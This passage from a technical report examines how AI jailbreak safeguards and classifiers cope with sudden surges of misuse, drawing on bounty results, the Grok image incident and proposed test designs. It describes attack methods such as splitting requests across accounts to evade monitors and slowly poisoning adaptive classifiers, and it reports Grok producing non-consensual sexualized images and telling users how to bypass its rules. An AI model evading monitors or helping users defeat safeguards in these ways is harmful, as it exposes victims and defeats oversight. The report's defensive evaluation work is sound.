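| Ordinary day | 100 | 5 | 2 | about 1,300 |
| Small burst | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | about 130 |
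| Large burst | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | about 13 |
| Large burst, new technique | 10,000 | 8,000 | 6,500 | about 3 |

Let $h$ be the harm from one successful attack and $c$ the cost of one wrongful block, in the same unit. With $A$ attacks and $N$ harmless requests, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

$$A\,\Delta d\;h > N\,\Delta f\;c$$

where $\Delta d$ is the gain in detection and $\Delta f$ the increase in the false positive rate. For known attacks, this gives three ranges. If preventing one attack is worth more than about 1,300 wrongful blocks, the lower threshold pays off even on an ordinary day, and the provider should have been using it all along. If it is worth fewer than 13, not even the large burst justifies the change. A temporary reduction makes sense only for harms in between.

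Anthropic chose a permanently strict setting for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model's cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. When they block a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This reduces $c$, because a wrongly blocked user loses some quality rather than the whole answer. The provider can therefore tolerate more wrongful blocks.

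The table counts attempts, and blocked attackers try again, so a lower threshold works better together with a limit on attempts per account.

A lower threshold also blocks more harmless requests the longer it stays in place. If a burst ends after two days but the threshold stays low for a month, the service blocks about 112,000 more harmless requests in the remaining 28 days and prevents about 84 attacks. To decide when to restore the old threshold, the provider can keep counting the requests that would have exceeded it. Once that count is back to normal, a burst of known attacks is probably over. The count is a poor guide to attacks that use a technique that scored low to begin with.

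### What classifiers cost to run

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes according to a list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic tested the first version on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations (Sharma et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23%.

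*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the successor. Anthropic measured it over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. The older rate of 0.38% counts conversations and the newer one counts queries, so the apparent sevenfold improvement is doubtful. The newer rate is only about a third lower than the production figure that the same paper gives for a last-generation system.

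| System | Refusals per million queries | Computing cost, last generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 730 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 380 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 360 | 27.8 |
| Production system with activation probe | 500 | 3.5 |

The reduction in computation is much clearer. The last column shows each system's computation relative to the earlier classifiers, not the main model. If those earlier classifiers added 23% to the main model's computation, as the 2025 version did, the production system would add less than 1%.

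This design also lets a provider check more traffic closely during a burst with relatively little extra compute. The activation probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the two. The provider could lower only the probe's threshold, so that the larger classifier reads, say, 11% of traffic. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the total would roughly double, to about 7 on the scale in the table. Users would notice little, but this helps only if the larger classifier recognizes the attack. If it doesn't, the provider has to lower the threshold for the final decision and accept more wrongful refusals.

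### When flags arrive faster than reviewers clear them

Human reviewers are much harder to add at short notice. Suppose a review team can clear $c$ flags an hour, the service normally produces $f_0$, and a burst raises this to $f$ for $B$ hours. Then

$$\text{backlog at the end} = (f-c)\,B, \qquad \text{hours to clear it} = \frac{(f-c)\,B}{c-f_0}$$

The example service normally produces about 46 flags an hour, so a team that can clear 60 keeps up. A burst of 10,000 known attacks in one day raises the rate to about 438 an hour. The backlog grows by 378 an hour and reaches roughly 9,000 by the end of the day. After that, the team can clear only 14 more flags an hour than arrive, so it needs about 26 days to clear the backlog. If reviewers work in order of arrival, the last flag of the burst waits more than six days.

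Doubling the team shortens the recovery from 26 days to just over four, because most of the added capacity goes into clearing the backlog. Lowering the threshold adds to the backlog. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the service produces about 212 flags an hour on an ordinary day, about 150 more than the original team can review. A provider that lowers the threshold therefore can't send all the new flags to that team.

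Grouping similar flags helps more than hiring more reviewers. If thousands of users paste the same jailbreak, one reviewer can decide about all the copies at once. Reviewing the most dangerous flags first limits the harm, but the less urgent ones, including many wrongful blocks, then wait even longer. Attackers can flood the reviewers. They can also make a safeguard block other people's harmless requests, as *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) demonstrated.

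A platform can meet its targets for review times despite a backlog of this kind. In May 2026, the social network X promised Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, that it would review users' reports of illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average over three months, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Suppose X reviewed each report in 12 hours on 89 days, but on one day received ten times the usual number and took 96 hours to review each one. The quarterly average would be about 20 hours, with 90% reviewed within 48. X would meet both targets even though everyone who reported content on the worst day waited four days. Ofcom found X's first quarterly figures within the agreed limits, but remained concerned about how well X removes illegal material.

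### The sexualized images made with Grok

The best-documented burst of misuse of an AI model so far also happened on X, where xAI's chatbot Grok answers users in public. According to a complaint by the state of Virginia, reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, xAI opened Grok's image tools to all users in December 2025. People soon began posting photographs of women, and sometimes of children, and asking Grok to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the result.

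Two groups estimated how many sexualized images Grok posted. For *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, New York Times journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and the other to classify images as sexual or not. They checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, were sexualized images of women.

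The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI tool classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, which scales up to about three million across all the images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That total includes an estimated 23,000 that appeared to show children.

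The sample is so large that chance could change the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children comes from about 100 images in the sample, so chance could change it by about a fifth. The definition of "sexualized" matters more than chance. The newspaper counted only women, which explains part of the gap between the two totals. The campaign group did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its total also includes people whom Grok invented from a text description.

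Three million images in eleven days averages about 11,000 an hour. Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that people used Grok to undress others without consent thousands of times an hour at the peak. The lower figure suggests that a good part of the three million did not come from undressing a real person, but the misuse was enormous by either count.

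Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by the 9th. On 9 January, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. It also blocked some functions in places where the content is illegal, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*. Both estimates of the number of images stop before the first of these restrictions, so they show how many a burst can produce while the provider changes little, but not how much the restrictions helped. If the images were spread evenly over time, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more.

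Charging for a feature removes casual users, and a payment may make the rest easier to identify, but people willing to pay can carry on. Virginia alleges that paying users did, and that users could still make such images in Grok's separate app and on its website after the January changes. Ofcom, however, credits the company with restricting the standalone service in January to prevent images of real people in revealing clothes. But investigators for Virginia found that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes told users how to get round them. In February, Reuters still obtained sexualized images after telling Grok that the people shown had not consented.

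Stopping new images also left some old ones online. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X on 15 January.

Governments reacted within days, but their investigations have been slow. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation that can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. By October it had finished gathering evidence but had not issued a provisional finding. A gap in British law also kept it from investigating image generation in the standalone service. The European Commission's investigation was still unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

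Oregon and Virginia sued Grok's developer in November under their consumer protection laws. The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn* lists 16 earlier plaintiffs, including Baltimore, and reports that the U.S. Justice Department argued in August that only the users were to blame. The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence after SpaceX bought xAI, says it tightened its protections promptly when it learned of the misuse.

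The Grok case shows what happens when there is no adequate safeguard. It tells us little about safeguards that adapt to slow change, since none of these accounts describes a threshold that rose with the traffic or a classifier that learned to misjudge requests. The researcher Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", and cites a report that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. This is an opinion piece, and the lawsuits have not yet settled the facts. But a burst that consists largely of people openly asking for prohibited content is the easiest kind to detect. The case is better evidence about response time and about how much misuse remains possible after a hurried restriction.

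### Facebook's temporary measures in 2020

In an earlier example, Facebook temporarily tightened its existing safeguards around the 2020 US presidential election. It prepared emergency measures, known inside the company as "break glass" measures. After polling day, it reduced the reach of posts that its systems merely predicted to be misinformation, which is much like lowering a threshold. It also limited the distribution of live videos about the election.

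Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, said in 2021 that the company turned off its election safeguards, or returned them to their old settings, as soon as the vote was over. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Facebook, replied that it had relaxed them only when data showed a return to more normal conditions, had kept some until February 2021 and had made others permanent. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook announced another round of emergency measures.

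The best evidence on the effect comes from *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook During the U.S. 2020 Election* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), which traced about a billion shared posts. Periods of aggressive moderation coincided with sharp drops in the spread of misinformation. The reach of political content in general also fell, though less, so ordinary political discussion was affected too. The study compares periods in which the news changed along with the measures, so it can't show how much misinformation returned because Facebook lifted the measures, let alone whether keeping them would have prevented the attack.

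### Restricting access before the surge

By 2026, providers of the most capable models were restricting dangerous features from the start instead of waiting for a surge. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access gradually through a separate programme.

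Anthropic divides access in a similar way. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and at launch went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. A jailbreak that spreads among the general public must therefore get past Fable 5's stricter safeguards. But those safeguards also limit people outside the approved group, such as an independent security researcher or a small hospital's only network engineer, even when there is no surge in misuse.

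A provider that has to restrict access before it can check who its users are may have to cut off people it is allowed to serve, as happened with Fable 5. Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the launch. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals immediately but could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm US Eastern time that day.

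Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. No known burst of misuse prompted the withdrawal or the new classifier. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, withdrawing the model was a major loss for every customer and did little to hinder attackers.

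Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that the response can match the danger. The proposed scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. A jailbreak that works on the first try and has already spread online would score high on the last two, even if it adds little to what attackers can do. Anthropic promises to begin emergency measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, but it sets no deadline for confirming it.

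## How safeguards are tested against short campaigns

A provider can measure how long it takes to confirm a severe jailbreak and act on it by staging a surge of misuse rather than waiting for a real one. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise responding to emerging risks in drills before release. Some drills should start unannounced at night or at the weekend, because staff would probably respond faster on a weekday morning, when everyone is at work.

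### What to measure

Many tests report only the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks. A campaign has a start and an end, so the order of events matters too. With $C$ for the campaign's length and $D$ for the time to detection, as before, five measures describe what happened:

- the probability of detection before the campaign ends, $P(D \le C)$, which testers estimate by running many campaigns;
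- the number of harmful answers before the first alarm;
- the response time, $R$;
- the number of extra harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, counted separately during the campaign and after it;
- the recovery time, from the end of the campaign until both error rates return to within a set margin of their old values and stay there.

The extra harmless blocks over any period are

$$X = \sum_t N_t\,(f_t - f_0)$$

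where $N_t$ is the number of harmless requests in hour $t$, $f_t$ the false positive rate in that hour and $f_0$ the normal rate. The recovery time has to cover the false negative rate as well. With the seven-day quantile window described earlier, a three-day burst left the threshold too high for six more days, during which users would have noticed nothing wrong.

Two safeguards with the same average can differ on all five. Suppose a campaign makes 1,000 attempts an hour for ten hours. Safeguard A misses 100 attempts every hour. Safeguard B misses 500 an hour for the first two hours, then none after staff lower its threshold. Both block 90% of the 10,000 attempts. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

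| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked over ten hours | 90% | 90% |
| Campaigns detected before they end, in 20 runs | 14 | 20 |
| First alarm in a typical run | after 6 hours | after 30 minutes |
| Harmful answers before the first alarm | 600 | 250 |
| Response time | 8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Extra harmless blocks during the campaign | 0 | about 1,300 |
| Extra harmless blocks afterwards | 0 | 8,000 |
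| Recovery time | 0 | 2 days |

A's patch arrives four hours after the last attack, but it disrupts no users. B's lower threshold raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5% on a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, and staff leave it in place for two days after the campaign ends.

The length of the test campaign also partly determines whether A or B looks better. Their averages are equal here only because the campaign lasts ten hours. In a two-hour campaign, attackers would get 200 harmful answers from A and 1,000 from B. In a five-day campaign, they would get 1,400 from A, whose patch arrives in hour 14, and still only 1,000 from B.

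Some harmful answers do far more damage than others, so Brown and colleagues recorded how far each attack got as well as counting harmful answers. When an attack was split up within one conversation, an ordinary monitor caught it, on average, while the attacker was still gaining access to the target. When the pieces came from many accounts, attackers could carry out essentially the whole exploit before the monitor reacted.

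### Four kinds of test

No common kind of test provides all of these measures.

| | Fixed set of attacks | Replay in time order | Inserted campaign | Live challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection before the end | no | only for recorded campaigns | yes | yes |
| Harmful answers before the alarm | no | only for recorded campaigns | yes | yes |
| Response time | no | simulated | simulated, or real in a drill | yes, if staff respond during the challenge |
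| Harmless requests blocked | at one moment | yes | yes | no |
| Recovery time | no | yes | yes | no |
| Attackers who react to refusals | no | no | only if testers program them to | yes |

In a test with a fixed set of attacks, the safeguard judges each attack once, and the order doesn't matter. Such a test takes few resources and is repeatable, so it works well for comparing two versions before release. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, a test on 10,000 generated jailbreaks found that the first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That leaves about 440 successful attacks. If they share a trick, anyone who learns it can get through almost every time.

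A replay feeds recorded traffic to the safeguard in the order it arrived and lets the safeguard learn only from earlier traffic. Piet and colleagues did this with ten months of jailbreaks. If engineers shuffled the records first, the classifier could train on December's jailbreaks before being tested on March's, which could inflate its score. Piet and colleagues note that the most accurate test would use a provider's own traffic, which outsiders cannot use for privacy reasons, and that most collections of jailbreaks lack the dates a replay needs.

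Even a perfect recording of past use can't show how attackers would respond to the safeguard being tested, because the people in it were reacting to a different one. When the tested safeguard blocks an attempt that originally succeeded, a real attacker would try something else, but the recording continues as if the attempt had worked. It also contains only the bursts of misuse that occurred during data collection.

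Inserting a campaign into harmless traffic solves that last problem, since testers choose when it starts, how large it is and which techniques it uses. They also know which requests they inserted, but they know less about the background traffic. If a million requests assumed to be harmless include 100 real attacks and the safeguard catches 95 of them, testers will count 95 correct flags as mistakes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the safeguard wrongly flags about 1,000 requests, so this error inflates the number of false flags by almost a tenth.

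The number of requests in such a test can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because 10,000 requests from one campaign test the safeguard against only one campaign. If a safeguard detects nine out of ten campaigns, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Brown and colleagues placed the same 50 attack tasks in five different samples of harmless traffic. This shows how much the background traffic affects the result, but it doesn't create 250 independent campaigns.

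In a live challenge, people try to get past a safeguard and change their approach when an attempt fails, so they can find techniques that nobody thought to put in a test set. But the organizers can't repeat the challenge under the same conditions, because the participants have learned from it. Challenges also don't normally include harmless users, so a safeguard that refused everything would get a perfect score.

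### Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025

The public test closest to a staged burst of misuse was Anthropic's demonstration of its first Constitutional Classifiers, which was open from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* describes eight levels about chemical weapons, all of which participants were meant to beat with one jailbreak.

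A participant passed all eight levels within six days. By then, participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours, The Decoder reports, citing Jan Leike of Anthropic. As of 9 February, nobody had passed all eight with a single universal jailbreak. According to the unofficial summary of the final results, four of the 339 active participants passed all the levels, one of them with what Anthropic judged a true universal jailbreak.

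That is roughly 11 hours and 900 messages per person, or about 50,000 messages a day in total. For a service that handles a million requests a day, this would be a modest burst, but the people behind it would be unusually determined, since most people in a real surge paste something that already works.

Hours of effort are a better guide to how well this safeguard holds up than the six days it lasted, because the number of people attacking it can change overnight. Ten times as many participants working at the same pace would have put in the same 3,700 hours in about 14 hours. The safeguard might have lasted somewhat longer than that, since they would also have duplicated much of each other's work.

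In an earlier, invitation-only bounty, by contrast, nobody got past all of the prototype's safeguards in two months, The Decoder reports. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 took part. The participants spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

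The numbers are too small to conclude that the prototype was stronger than the version in the public challenge, or that the public was more inventive than the invited testers. If finding a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours on average, an equally strong safeguard would survive 4,720 hours about 28% of the time by chance.

The count of four also leaves out people who could have joined a burst of misuse by copying a universal jailbreak before Anthropic responded, because the challenge only measured how hard the first discovery was. Once one person posts a universal jailbreak, everybody else can use it without spending 11 hours finding their own.

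### Later results

Anthropic kept testing later versions with paid outsiders. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions. Each answer must be at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards, judged by a set list of criteria.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
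|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Counting vulnerabilities per query adjusts for the different amounts of testing, but not for the small number found. If the first two systems were equally weak, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the newer one about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments before testing the two-stage system.

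The time it took to find an attack supports the same conclusion, though with even fewer cases. Testers found four attacks on the last-generation system that worked for all eight questions, and they reported spending 27 hours on average to find them. Against the classifier that reads the whole exchange, testers found only one such attack, after 100 hours. Bounty participants found none for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore weak evidence about what a well-equipped group could do.

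The production system, which adds an activation probe, went through more than 1,700 hours of testing. It had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities of these systems, and nobody found a jailbreak that consistently produced highly detailed answers to all the questions.

Some successful attacks also make the model's answers worse. Successful attacks on the last-generation system generally split up a request or disguised the reply. When Anthropic tried two attacks of this sort with Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Counting harmful answers without considering their quality would therefore overstate what such attackers gain. But the gap between the two results suggests that other attacks may reduce accuracy less, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find some.

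### What official guidance asks about change after release

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) divides evaluation into five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which actors they must stop, describes the safeguards, and gathers evidence that they work, partly through third parties. It then plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough.

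The institute recommends reassessing safeguards after release because those that were strong enough at launch may fail when new jailbreaks appear. It also lists maintenance safeguards, which keep the other safeguards effective over time, as a separate category. Under this scheme, a developer should describe and test its procedure for patching a classifier. The institute's summary sets no interval for reassessment and no limit on response time, which is understandable in guidance meant for many kinds of threat. But a developer that reassessed its safeguards every three months could claim to follow the guidance, and a one-day burst would then end on average about six weeks before the next assessment.

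The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of the institute's own tests of leading models, including tests of their safeguards. Repeated outside testing can show whether new models are harder to jailbreak than old ones. But the time an expert needs to find a first jailbreak is only part of what matters in a burst of misuse, because it doesn't measure how quickly the jailbreak spreads or how quickly the provider reacts.

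American guidance is at an earlier stage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues unsolved problems and sets no test standard. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Workshop participants wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. They also asked whether monitoring should follow a schedule or respond to events, and how often to re-evaluate a system.

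Safeguards probably need both scheduled and triggered checks. Scheduled checks suit drift, which raises no alarm on any particular day, while a burst needs a triggered one. One question from the workshops was how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. If a safeguard adjusts itself every night, a steady flag rate may mean that traffic hasn't changed, or that it has changed and the threshold has moved with it. Staff can't tell which from the flag rate alone, so they would need to run a frozen copy of the safeguard alongside the live one and compare the two.

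### Why updating safeguards are hard to test

A frozen classifier stays the same after it is tested, but one that keeps updating may change before the testers finish their report. How it changes depends on the traffic it receives, so two identical copies that get different traffic from Monday to Thursday may judge the same request differently on Friday. Testers can deal with this by saving a copy of the safeguard at each stage and repeating the campaign from each saved copy.

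Testing can also skew later results. If the provider trains on the testers' attacks, the next version may learn those testers' habits and get better at stopping them, but not anyone else. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer learn from testers' queries only through its ordinary patching process, as it would from real attackers.

Testing can also make daily patching look almost useless, a subtler problem that they discuss in an appendix. The slow novice described earlier can use only about three answers a day, so the developer may well have closed a universal jailbreak by the time that person needs more. A paid tester doesn't have to do anything with the answers, and could use the same jailbreak on the whole list of questions in an afternoon.

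To correct this, the developer in the example patches the safeguard every 24 hours or after a tester has obtained $N$ answers, whichever comes first. $N$ is the most answers a real user could benefit from in a day, which is three in this example. After three answers, the tester has to find a way around the patched safeguard, much as the slow attacker would the next morning. If the patch takes 16 hours to train, as at Sangfor, the tester has to pause until it is ready.

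This adjustment suits one patient person, but it would badly understate a burst of misuse. If a jailbreak appears on a forum in the morning and a thousand people each get three answers before the nightly patch, they get 3,000 answers in total, while the adjusted test stops at three. The adjustment doesn't help with automated hacking either, because an attacker's software may use thousands of answers in a day. $N$ would then be in the thousands, and the daily patch would nearly always come first. A test of short campaigns should keep the patch on its real schedule and count what the whole crowd gets.

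Good safeguards make patching harder to test, because testers rarely find a jailbreak to patch. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited versions of each jailbreak that is found and giving each version to a different tester. This yields more observations and reduces the role of luck. But the results from twenty versions of one jailbreak can't be treated as twenty separate discoveries, because they show only how the patch handles variations of that jailbreak.

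Another problem with long tests is that testers eventually get questions they have already answered. They can then recognize a wrong answer that a real novice might follow for weeks. The developer can penalize wrong submissions to reflect the time a novice would lose, but this works only while the testers don't know the answers. Alternatively, the developer can let them submit freely, perhaps once every five minutes, which Clymer and colleagues choose for their main example. The most cautious option is to tell every tester the answer at the start and forbid them from simply having the model repeat it. This makes the safeguard look weaker than it is, but keeps every round equally hard.

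Testers know what they sent, so a test usually has perfect labels. Rao and colleagues cite research that found labels in real use are often late, expensive or missing. If a safeguard that updates as it runs gets the right label for every attack within seconds, it will do better in the test than it could in service. Testers should therefore delay the labels and make some of them wrong, at rates taken from the provider's review team.

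### A proposed comparison

To test directly whether safeguards that adapt to slow change still work during a burst of misuse, evaluators could start with two identical copies of one safeguard, both set to a false positive rate of 0.1%. One copy would stay frozen, while the other would recalculate its threshold, retrain and receive emergency patches exactly as it would in service. Both would get the same attacks and the same harmless traffic of a million requests a day.

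| Condition | What testers send | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless drift | Chemistry questions rise by two percentage points over 30 days, and attacks stay at 100 a day | Harmless requests blocked |
| Burst of known attacks | 10,000 attacks in one day, using techniques from the training data | Harmful answers, recovery time |
| Burst of new attacks | The same number, using a technique kept out of training and calibration | Detection before the end, response time |
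| Slow poisoning | An attacker supplies 1% of traffic for 60 days to mislead the updates, then attacks for one day | Harmful answers on the last day |

Each burst should run twice, once on day 1 and once on day 30 of the harmless drift. Let $F$ be the number of harmful answers from the frozen copy and $U$ the number from the updating one. The advantage of updating on a given day is

$$G = F - U$$

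On day 1 the copies differ only in how they react during the burst, but by day 30 they also differ in the effects of a month of updates. If $G_{30}$ is smaller than $G_1$, adapting to harmless change has weakened the safeguard against bursts. If it is larger, the updates have helped. Alongside these figures, testers must report how many harmless requests each copy blocked, since either copy could give fewer harmful answers by blocking more requests of every kind.

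How much such a test can show depends on the number of campaigns. By the usual formula, testers need about 60 campaigns for each copy to have an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 90% from one of 70%. Sixty separate 90-day runs, with six hours of retraining each day, would need 32,400 hours of training. Burst tests can need much less training. Testers can run the month of drift once, save the result and start every burst from that saved copy, though they should repeat the month a few times in case one history was unusual. They can't do this for poisoning, because the attack consists of the history itself.

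Scripted attacks would miss the way people learn from refusals, so the burst of new attacks should also be run with human testers. Each copy needs its own group of testers, with equal skills, pay and hours across groups, because people who attacked both could use what they learned from one against the other. The result would apply only to the update rules tested. For example, a provider that recalculates its threshold from confirmed harmless requests might do well even if one that uses the quantile rule fails.

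Four published experiments each cover part of this comparison, but none puts one safeguard through all the conditions. Piet and colleagues ran fixed and self-trained detectors on the same ten months of data, which had few sudden changes and no attacker who adapted. Peng and colleagues measured defences against new jailbreaks before and after an update, but didn't track time or use a stream of traffic. Brown and colleagues inserted campaigns into traffic and measured the time to detection, but their monitor gathers evidence in clusters and doesn't retrain its classifier. Kloft and Laskov studied slow poisoning of a detector whose harmless traffic never drifts. These results can't simply be combined, because a classifier that updates well on Piet's data might be easy to poison, and none of the experiments tested both on the same classifier.
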